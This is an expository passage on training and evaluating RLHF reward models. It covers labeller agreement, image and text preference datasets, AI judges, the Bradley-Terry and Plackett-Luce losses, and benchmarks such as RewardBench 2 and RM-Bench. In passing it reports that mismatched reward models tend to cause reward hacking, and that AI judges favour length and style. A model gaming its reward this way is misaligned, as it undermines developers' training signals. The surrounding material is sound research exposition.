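Developers also choose labellers in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues tested candidates partly on how often their rankings and flags for sensitive text matched the researchers' own, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Bai and colleagues judged crowdworkers by the quality of their conversations, which was easier to check. For images, *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) used a test built from 600 pairs that 20 professional artists had judged. Candidates had to answer at least 16 of 20 pairs correctly, and someone guessing at random would pass about 0.6% of the time. Such tests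 screen out careless people but also favour those who share the testers' taste.

### Disagreement and the limit it sets

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The held-out labellers, who had not taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening does not explain the level of agreement. In Stiennon and colleagues' earlier work on summarisation, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

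These figures limit how accurate a reward model can be, though the limit is not the agreement rate itself. Suppose a share $q$ of labellers would choose the more popular output of a pair. Two labellers picked at random agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. A perfect reward model always chooses the more popular output, so it matches a random labeller with probability $q$. If $q$ is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement means a best possible accuracy of 83.6%. If labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy is only 72.6%. Any other mixture falls in between, so for an agreement rate $a$:

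$$a\;\le\;\text{best accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose comparisons they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by labellers left out of training. The first figure could be close to the highest accuracy possible or about 11 points below it, and the rate at which labellers agree with each other is not enough to determine which.

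Some disagreement comes from mistakes, which average out with more labels per pair. Most InstructGPT comparisons had one labeller because of cost. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair and trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%, which removes mistakes but also contested cases. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the split as the label, so if seven of ten people chose A, the label is 0.7 for A.

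Extra labels help less when people have no settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect stable preferences, some depend on how the question was asked, and some have no preference behind them. Other disagreements reflect real differences between groups of people, and checking should not remove them.

### Why comparisons go stale

Comparisons cover only outputs from the models that people judged. As training improves the generator, the reward model has to score replies unlike those in its training data. The task also gets harder, because telling a good reply from a slightly better one takes finer judgement than telling good from bad. The final reward model of Bai and colleagues predicted 74% of workers' choices between replies from the initial model, 70% between replies that an earlier reward model had selected (usually as the best of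 16), and 67% between replies from generators trained with RLHF.

The team updated the models roughly every week for about five weeks. Each time, they had crowdworkers compare replies from the best generator they could train, added the results to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and generator. RLHF makes a generator's replies less varied, so they kept several versions in use at once. This process added 22,000 comparisons for helpfulness and none for harmlessness.

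Crowdworkers clearly preferred the refreshed models, but these models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter generators and identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons of the initial model's replies. The other used the same number, split equally among the initial model, the best-of-16 replies and the refreshed generators. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the generator trained on the mixture, so better data helped even when the amount was the same. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the weekly refresh, because the best-of-16 replies made up a third of the mixture.

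### Image preference datasets

Several teams have published large sets of image comparisons along with reward models trained on them. Ma and colleagues give these details:

| Dataset and reward model | Images | Pairs | Who chose | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB, for ImageReward | 50,000 | 137,000 | Annotators | One of two |
| Pick-a-Pic, for PickScore | 638,000 | 584,000 | Users | One of two |
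| HPDv2, for HPSv2 | Over 430,000 | 798,000 | Annotators, 10 per pair | One of two |
| HPDv3, for HPSv3 | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | Annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, and Midjourney users | One of two, or one of four |

HPDv3's annotators compared images on beauty, match to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed rule for weighing them. A vote for an image may therefore mean that it followed the prompt better or only that it looked nicer.

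Image datasets also become outdated. HPDv2 covers generators only up to Stable Diffusion 2.0, so Ma and colleagues built HPDv3, which adds images from newer models and 57,759 high-quality photographs to represent the highest level of quality. They report that average agreement between annotators was 76.5% for HPDv3, compared with 59.9% for HPDv2, and attribute the increase to better dataset construction. Some of the increase may come from the wider range of quality, which makes many pairs easier to judge.

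HPDv3 also includes 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator that shows four pictures per prompt and lets the user pick one. Each pick gives three comparisons, between the chosen picture and each of the others, but doesn't rank the other three. The users wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted, whereas an annotator has to guess. But nobody tested the users' judgement, and all the pictures came from one company's generator. Public comparison sites collect such votes on a larger scale. Arena, for example, has about five million votes on images.

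### Labels from AI judges

An AI judge is much cheaper than a person. The best-known early method is constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model first revises its own replies to fit a written list of principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. It then generates pairs of replies, and an AI judge picks the one in each pair that better fits the principles. Developers then train the reward model on those choices. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites work by Harrison Lee and colleagues (2024) in which AI feedback matched human feedback on summarisation and dialogue.

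A reward model trained this way learns the judge's preferences, so more labels cannot correct the judge's biases. These biases vary with the material. For answers with citations, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that AI judges' preferences differed substantially from people's and in some cases depended on superficial features such as length or the year of a cited source. AI judges may also be too decisive. In a small test for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of AI judges picked a winner in about 77% of comparisons, while a majority of human annotators did so in about 59%.

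*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) directly compares human and AI judgments of grammar corrections. Four people judged 100 pairs that three AI judges had already labelled. When the people reached a consensus, the AI label matched it 77.4% of the time if the AI judges had been unanimous and 57.9% if they had split two to one. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore reduces disagreement with people but doesn't eliminate it.

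In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtering a set of existing public pairs raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points when AI judges did it and by 2.3 points when people did. Showing the AI judges similar pairs that people had labelled added 0.9 points over unaided AI judging. These results are good evidence for careful human checking, but not for human judgement alone, because the people had search engines and AI assistants. The AI judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

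### Signals from ordinary use

People also reveal what they think of a chatbot's replies as they use it, at no labelling cost. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. About 82% of these messages gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Most of the explicit feedback is negative because satisfied users rarely mention that they are satisfied.

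Some complaints are also unfair, since users object when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find and correct 572 such cases among roughly 186,000 examples. The correction raised their smaller reward model's accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts where refusal was right, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts that deserved a normal answer.

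The advantage of ordinary users is that there are many of them. Peng and colleagues got better reward models from datasets of the same size when ten times as many people gave the feedback.

A chatbot can also show its users two replies and ask which they prefer, although some will click without reading. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes generating the two replies with different models, using each user's past choices to estimate how attentive they are, and training only on the attentive users' labels.

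## Training the reward model

The reward model's training loss can be derived in a few lines from the Bradley-Terry model, which converted scores into probabilities in the South African president example. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published that model in 1952.

### From choices to a loss

Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength $s$. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

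$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}$$

A network's score $r$ can be negative, so Lambert's textbook sets $s=e^{r}$, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

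Now take $N$ preference pairs, and call the winner of each pair $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. If the labels are independent, the probability that the model assigns to all of them is the product of the $N$ separate probabilities. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimise:

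$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The same loss works for pictures. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, write it with a label $y$ that is 1 if the person chose A and 0 if the person chose B:

$$-y\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-y)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

In this form, the label can also be the fraction of labellers who preferred one output to the other. Lai and colleagues describe training as adjusting the predicted win probabilities until they match the win rates in the human data.

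### What one label does to the scores

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. It then predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time. Write $d=r_w-r_l$ for the winner's lead over the loser. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d)-1$, so the two possible labels have these effects:

| | The person chose A | The person chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's lead, $d$ | 1 | −1 |
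| Probability the model gave this choice | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Gradient, $\sigma(d)-1$ | −0.27 | −0.73 |

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so in both cases the update raises the winner's score relative to the loser's. The update is 2.7 times as strong when the label contradicts the model as when it agrees. If 73% of people choose A, the frequent weak updates and the less frequent strong ones cancel out, and the gap stays at 1.

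The loss is the same for a misclick and a sincere minority opinion. If the model scores A three points above B, a mistaken label for B gives a loss of 3.05 and a gradient of magnitude 0.95, about twenty times that of a correct label. If everyone prefers A but one label in ten is wrong, the gap settles at log 9, or about 2.2, and the model predicts 90% agreement when it should predict nearly 100%. A still scores higher, so random mistakes mainly make the model underconfident. Systematic mistakes, such as a habit of choosing the longer reply, do more harm because they can reverse the ranking.

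How far the network's weights move also depends on the pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the full gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta L=(\sigma(d)-1)\,\nabla_\theta(r_w-r_l)$$

When two outputs are nearly identical, the network represents them with nearly identical vectors, and the gradients of their scores almost cancel. For example, two solutions to a programming problem may differ in one line that makes one of them fail, but the pair produces only a small update, even if the model scores the failing solution higher. Xie and colleagues found that on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, pairs of answers to reasoning problems had the most similar vectors and produced the weakest updates.

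Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance between vectors divided by that pair's own distance. It raised scores on the reasoning pairs by more than 5%. NormBT suits carefully checked data, in which a small difference usually matters. In noisier data, two similar outputs may be equally good, and NormBT would then give more weight to an arbitrary label.

Meta trained Llama 2's reward model with the loss $-\log\sigma(d-m)$, where $d$ is the preferred reply's score minus the other's and the margin $m$ reflects the strength of the preference. In Lambert's example, a reply rated 5 against one rated 2 has a margin of 3, so the model must score the first well above the second for the loss to be small. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after its benefit diminished with scale.

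### Rankings

If a labeller ranks $K$ outputs, the simplest method is to split the ranking into pairs and average their losses, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Each of their batches had 64 prompts and could contain up to 2,304 comparisons.

The Plackett-Luce model instead treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best output from all $K$, then the best of those left, and so on:

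$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}$$

For three replies with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top reply ranks first with probability 0.67, and the middle one ranks above the last with probability 0.73. The ranking therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Multiplying the three pairwise probabilities gives 0.47. The numbers differ because pairs treated as independent can form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In this example, the pairwise method assigns about 13% of the probability to circles, which a ranking can never contain. Plackett-Luce more accurately describes how a ranking arises, and the developers of the Starling chat models used it. Averaging pairs has the practical advantage that it also works when labellers compared only two outputs.

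### The constant that comparisons leave open

Add a constant $c(x)$ to the score of every output for one prompt. Every gap stays the same:

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big)=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all outputs for a prompt does not change the loss, the gradient or the ranking of those outputs. Since labellers compare outputs for the same prompt, the constant can differ from prompt to prompt, and no number of comparisons will determine it. A poem that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about tax that scores 1.

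Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt rarely matters in reinforcement learning, because the generator cannot choose its prompts and the constant changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. GRPO removes the constant by comparing each reply with others for the same prompt, and *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that GRPO therefore doesn't need a common reward scale across prompts. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by a single number so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero, which sets the overall level but doesn't change the differences between prompts.

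A rule based on the raw score is riskier. Rufus-Air applied its length penalty only to positive scores, so which responses it penalized depended partly on where the reward model's zero happened to fall after training.

The constant matters most when developers use scores to pick training data from many prompts at once. To test this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, took 378 prompts with four replies each and kept the highest-scoring 30% of all the replies. People had rated every reply for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With six open reward models, the selected replies averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other replies to the same prompt. This kept the order within each prompt the same but lowered the average rating of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

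So the constant is informative in practice, even though the loss does not constrain it. This is probably because the same weights score every prompt, and features that mark a good reply to one prompt also raise scores on others.

Ratings can determine the constant directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models of 1.7 billion parameters with and without each prompt's average rating as an extra target. The extra target improved the selected replies by 0.12 points but lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%. That trade is worth making for filtering a dataset, but probably not for reinforcement learning.

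### A language model with one output

Most reward models for text are language models with a different last layer. The usual output layer converts a vector that represents the text so far into next-token probabilities. Developers remove this layer and put in a scalar head, which outputs one number:

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{w}^{\top}h(x,y)+b$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the vector at the last token of the reply, and $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are the parameters of the head. The score is read at the last token because only that position has access to the whole reply. Each position in a language model can use only the tokens up to and including its own.

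In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, $h$ has 4,096 components, so the head needs only about 4,096 weights. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stayed fixed, training would amount to logistic regression on the difference between two vectors. In practice, developers usually train the whole network, so that the vectors come to reflect what people prefer.

### Size, starting model and passes over the data

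Larger reward models generally predict preferences better, but with diminishing returns. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models of six sizes from the Qwen3 family on the same public preference pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 83.9% at 0.6 billion parameters to 90.3% at 4 billion and 93.2% at 14 billion, but only to 93.5% at 32 billion. These figures are far above InstructGPT's 72%, probably because the public dataset had been filtered to remove doubtful pairs.

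A reward model that predicts better does not always produce a better generator. Ouyang and colleagues found that a 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss than their 6-billion-parameter one, but in early experiments, training with the smaller model produced equally strong generators.

The choice of base model can matter as much as its size. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) improved performance by up to 14% over the most common choice by changing only the base model. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged mathematics better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, so a reward model evidently keeps much of its base model's ability.

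A reward model also keeps some of the base model's values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) used reward models to score every possible one-token answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favored "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

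Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference between the Gemma and Llama versions shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more largely removed it, but did not close the gap between Qwen and the other two. A reward model evidently keeps some of what it started with after training on human labels, though the size of the effect on ordinary replies is uncertain because the tests used very short answers to questions about values.

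It may also help to start the reward model and the generator from the same model family. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train one generator against 17 reward models, and the results were much worse when the reward model came from a different line of fine-tuned models. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the finished model. But Rufus-Air, a GLM model, improved at creative writing with a reward model built on Qwen.

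Most developers train for a single pass over the data. The loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' scores grows, so a large network can keep lowering it by memorising which reply won. Ouyang and colleagues found that extra passes quickly made predictions on held-out pairs worse. But when Malik and colleagues picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of base model and data, eight of the 18 had trained for two passes. Several of their reward models trained for more than one pass also worked well in PPO. One pass is a sensible default, and developers can use held-out pairs to check whether a second one helps.

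### Scoring pictures

A reward model for pictures has to read both the prompt and the image. PickScore (2023) uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained to give matching captions and pictures similar vectors. One encoder converts the prompt to a vector and the other converts the picture, and the score is the scaled dot product of the two:

$$r(x,y)=\tau\;E_{\text{text}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(y)$$

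Fine-tuning on people's choices shifts the vectors so that preferred pictures score higher. ImageReward (2023) starts from BLIP, a related model in which the text layers can attend to parts of the picture. A small network then turns the combined features into a score.

HPSv3 (2025) uses a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. Ma and colleagues pass the prompt and image through it, then feed the resulting vector to a small network that produces the score, much as in a reward model for text. They chose a vision-language model for its stronger representations of images and text.

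Builders of reward models wanted something stronger than CLIP because it encodes the prompt and the picture separately and compares them only in a final dot product. This makes it hard to tell "a red cube on a blue ball" from "a blue cube on a red ball", because both contain the same objects and colours. CLIP's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, and current image prompts are often longer. A vision-language model can relate each phrase to each region of the picture over many layers, and can draw on what it learned from text. It needs more compute, which matters when training involves scoring many thousands of pictures. HPSv3 uses a vision-language model, but it also had newer and larger training data than its predecessors, so comparing the finished models does not isolate the benefit of the encoder.

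HPSv3 also differs in that it predicts a range of plausible scores for each picture, described by a mean and a spread. If the ranges for two pictures overlap heavily, the predicted preference is close to 50%, and a surprising label changes the model less. Ma and colleagues added this because annotators are inconsistent on hard pairs.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

A single score doesn't show why an output did well, so some reward models have a head that predicts several scores, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and learn each from people's ratings. Three of the six models in *Poolwise* do this. Because the ratings are absolute, they also provide some information about the constant for each prompt.

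Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how much better each reward model's selection would have been if the model had kept its ranking within each prompt but divided its picks among the prompts perfectly. The selections would have improved by 0.36 to 0.42 points for models trained on ratings and by 0.43 to 0.48 points for models trained on comparisons. The difference is in the expected direction, but the models also had different base models and data.

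Reinforcement learning still needs one number, so the scores for each quality must be weighted and combined. ArmoRM, one of the three, uses a small extra network to set the weights according to the prompt. Separate scores are worth the extra labels when the qualities conflict and developers expect to change the balance, as the Qwen-Image-2.0 team did during training. They add little if labellers give every quality nearly the same mark.

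### Scores for tokens and steps

A standard reward model's scores are unreliable for half-finished replies. When Nikulkov used the scores at the midpoint of two replies to predict which was better, standard models were right only 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their training had never used the scores at those positions.

Two established kinds of reward model give finer scores on reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model learns from whether the final answer was right and predicts at every token how likely the solution is to be correct. Its training needs no preference pairs, but every token in a solution gets the same label, so faulty steps are labelled correct when they happen to lead to a right answer. A process reward model learns from a label on each step, usually "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect".

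Nikulkov found a cheaper option that uses ordinary preference pairs. Write $r_k$ for the score after token $k$ of a reply with final token $K$. For both replies in each pair, the method adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$a\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_K)^2+b\sum_{k<K}(r_k-r_{k+1})^2$$

Training treats the later score in each bracket as fixed, so the earlier score moves towards it. Each $r_k$ thus becomes an estimate of the final score given the reply so far. Midpoint accuracy rose to 88.9% for the largest model, with no loss of accuracy at the end of the reply. In one example, a model listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at that token, then partly recovered as the model wrote the later numbers correctly.

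Labels for each step are still more informative. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov's method scored 44.9 and a process reward model trained on such labels scored 78.3. The process reward model had 72 billion parameters and Nikulkov's had 8 billion, so the labels may explain only part of the difference. Paying for step labels makes sense when solutions are long and an expert can check each step. For general chat, the main benefit of finer scores is efficiency. Besides the reward model, PPO normally needs a value model to estimate the final reward from a partial reply. Using one model as both cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with equally good replies.

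### Critiques and rubrics

A reward model with a scalar head produces its score in a single forward pass. A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and writes an assessment before giving its judgment, so it can first work through a calculation or check a claim. Any capable language model can do this when prompted, but developers also train models specifically for it. *CE-RM* (2026) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples and then applies reinforcement learning. The resulting model scores one reply at a time, which suits reinforcement learning better than comparing two replies. All generative reward models have the drawback of requiring extra compute, because they must generate text to assess each rollout.

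A rubric divides the judgement of a reply into a list of criteria. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for each prompt before training starts. During training, a smaller language model marks each criterion as met (1), partly met (0.5) or not met (0). It also gives the whole reply a mark out of ten, and programs check exact requirements such as length. Suppose three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and the reply meets the first, partly meets the second and misses the third. The rubric score is $(3+1+0)/6$, or 0.67. If the overall mark is 8 out of 10 and the reply passes the length check, the reward is the average of 0.67, 0.8 and 1, or 0.82.

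The paper compares the system with other scorers on RewardBench 2, which has reward models pick out the best replies:

| Scorer | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, scalar head | 77.6 | 66.2 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as judge | 84.4 | 61.8 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with rubrics, overall mark and programs | 88.1 | 71.0 | 79.5 | 85.1 |

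The small scalar model has the best factuality score and nearly the best overall score, and it takes by far the least compute to run, so it remains a strong default for general chat. Judges that write text are better at mathematics, where finding the right answer takes some reasoning. Rubrics and programs help most on prompts with precise instructions, which the Rufus-Air team's reward model could not score reliably.

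The rubric system uses no human preference labels, so the language models that write and apply the criteria determine what counts as a good reply. Its scores all run from 0 to 1, but they are not fully comparable across prompts because a 0.8 on a demanding rubric may represent a better reply than a 0.8 on an easy one.

As a training reward, it improved all four generators in the study, by an average of 4.7 to 8.7 points across five tests. Every generator improved on both of the tests that use programs to check whether replies follow instructions. The gains on the three writing and chat tests are weaker evidence, because language models grade those tests too.

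## Testing the reward model before using it

Training a generator against a reward model takes far more computation than scoring a few thousand preference pairs, so it makes sense to test the reward model first. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred output the higher score, and random guessing would get 50%.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

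The test pairs and their prompts should be absent from the training data, so that memorised labels cannot raise the score.

A perfect reward model would score at least as high as the rate at which labellers agree with each other. If they agree on 73% of pairs, a reward model that scores 65% has room to improve, while one that scores 75% may not. Accuracy above 90%, as in Nikulkov's tests, usually means that the test set contains no pairs that labellers disagree on, though leaked test data can also cause it.

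A high score on held-out pairs can still mislead, because the replies usually come from models other than the generator being trained. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured the effect of this mismatch. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges and trained five new reward models for one generator, Pythia-2.8B. The five differed in how many of their training prompts came with pairs of that generator's own replies, while the other prompts came with pairs from UltraFeedback.

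| Prompts with the generator's own replies | Accuracy on the generator's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model that scored highest on UltraFeedback scored lowest on the replies that mattered for training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination of scores trained the generator poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

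The more useful test is therefore to sample two replies per prompt from the model that will go through RLHF and have people compare them. If the reward model agrees with people on about 70% of 400 such pairs, the margin of error is about 4.5 points either way. A sample of that size can reveal a ten-point drop from the held-out score, but not a two-point one.

### RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

Public benchmarks let developers compare reward models without collecting new labels. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests that people typed to chatbots. In most domains, each prompt comes with one correct reply and three wrong ones. The reward model must give the correct reply the highest score, which random guessing would do 25% of the time.

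| Domain | Prompts | What makes a reply correct |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models independently judge it accurate |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It has the right answer, which the team checked by hand |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a written rubric requires |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the prompt, while the wrong replies answer altered versions |
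| Ties | 102 | It is one of several valid answers |

The Ties prompts are questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every valid answer above every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should be larger than the spread among the valid ones. If "red" scores 2.1, "green" 1.9 and "brown" 0.5, the model passes. A model that strongly preferred red to green would push the generator towards one answer even though both are valid. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

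*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for a different weakness, rewarding style over substance. In most of the roughly 1,300 items, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect reply, so a reward model cannot score well by recognising the stronger writer. For chat, GPT-4o inserted factual errors and people checked them. For code and mathematics, the team sampled many solutions and used unit tests or known answers to select one correct and one incorrect solution.

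GPT-4o then rewrote each reply so that it existed in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons. Three are Easy (the right reply has the richer style), three are Normal (the styles match) and three are Hard (the wrong reply has the richer style). In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

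The best reward model in the 2024 study scored 89.0% on Easy pairs but 46.6% on Hard ones, which is worse than guessing. Scores have risen a lot since then. The table also includes *Skill-RM* (2026), a language-model judge that follows a packaged evaluation procedure, and the rubric system from *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*.

| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
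|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 73.1 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B (2025) | 84.1 | 92.8 |
| Skill-RM with Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | 85.0 | 91.5 |
| Rubrics, overall mark and programs with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (2026) | 85.1 | 91.1 |

The last three are too close to rank with confidence. On Hard pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2 gets 86.5% and the rubric system 87.1%. A larger judge is not always better. Skill-RM's scores fell to 82.9 and 84.2 with a 122-billion-parameter model.

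### A benchmark for pictures

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of outputs for each of four tasks, including text-to-image generation and image editing. The outputs come from 23 models and agents. The correct choice in each pair is the one that human experts preferred. The team kept only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed, so people score above 90%. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% to 80% across the tasks. GPT-4o, which many researchers had been using as a judge, scored 59%.

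Specialised reward models for pictures have improved too. *HPSv3++* (2026) reports 86.7% accuracy on test pairs from HPDv3, 9.8 points above HPSv3, but 76.3% on GenAI-Bench. The HPDv3 score is probably higher partly because the model was trained on similar pictures.

A small custom test can target one skill. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (2026) uses 365 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair generated from the correct prompt and the other from an altered prompt. The language-model judges received each pair in both orders, since some favour whichever picture comes first.

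### Do the scores predict the trained model?

Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of a reward model. One is best-of-N sampling, in which the generator writes several replies and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. They ran this with 16 replies and 113 reward models, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on these tests.

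Benchmark scores were much less closely linked to results after reinforcement learning. In the team's PPO runs with 17 reward models, the generator averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training. Poor reward models gave poor results, but most of those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark raised the generator's average to about 60. The exceptions were reward models from a different model line than the generator and those whose training prompts differed from the ones used in PPO.

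Other benchmarks are also unreliable predictors of RLHF results. The correlation between RM-Bench scores and PPO results was 0.55, based on only four reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and RLHF results among the top reward models. Benchmarks are good for rejecting weak reward models, but they are little help in choosing which of several decent ones to train against.

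A more accurate judge can also train a worse generator. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained some judges of creative writing to reason before choosing a story and others to answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size. But when the judges compared new stories from a generator during its training, the answer-only judges produced the better generator in seven of eight matched settings. This result is tentative because the final ratings came from another answer-only judge, which may share the preferences of the answer-only judges used in training. A follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

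### Accurate but too flat

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation for part of this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy-gradient algorithm also uses the distances between them. Suppose that a generator produces four replies to a prompt with equal probability, and two invented reward models score them:

| Reply | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.80 | 0.53 |
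| Second | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Worst | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Reward variance | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Both rank the replies perfectly. Reward variance is the average squared distance between a reply's score and the mean score for that prompt, over replies drawn from the generator:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\right]$$

A simplified generator has one adjustable number per reply, and each reply's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to a reply's number is $\pi(y\mid x)\,(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))$. For the best reply, this gradient is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 with A and 0.0075 with B. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the best reply's probability rises from 25% to 26.9% with A, but only to 25.2% with B.

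The KL penalty makes the difference permanent. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the best reply's probability levels off at 86% with A and 33% with B, because B's gains in score are too small to offset the penalty for moving further from the reference model.

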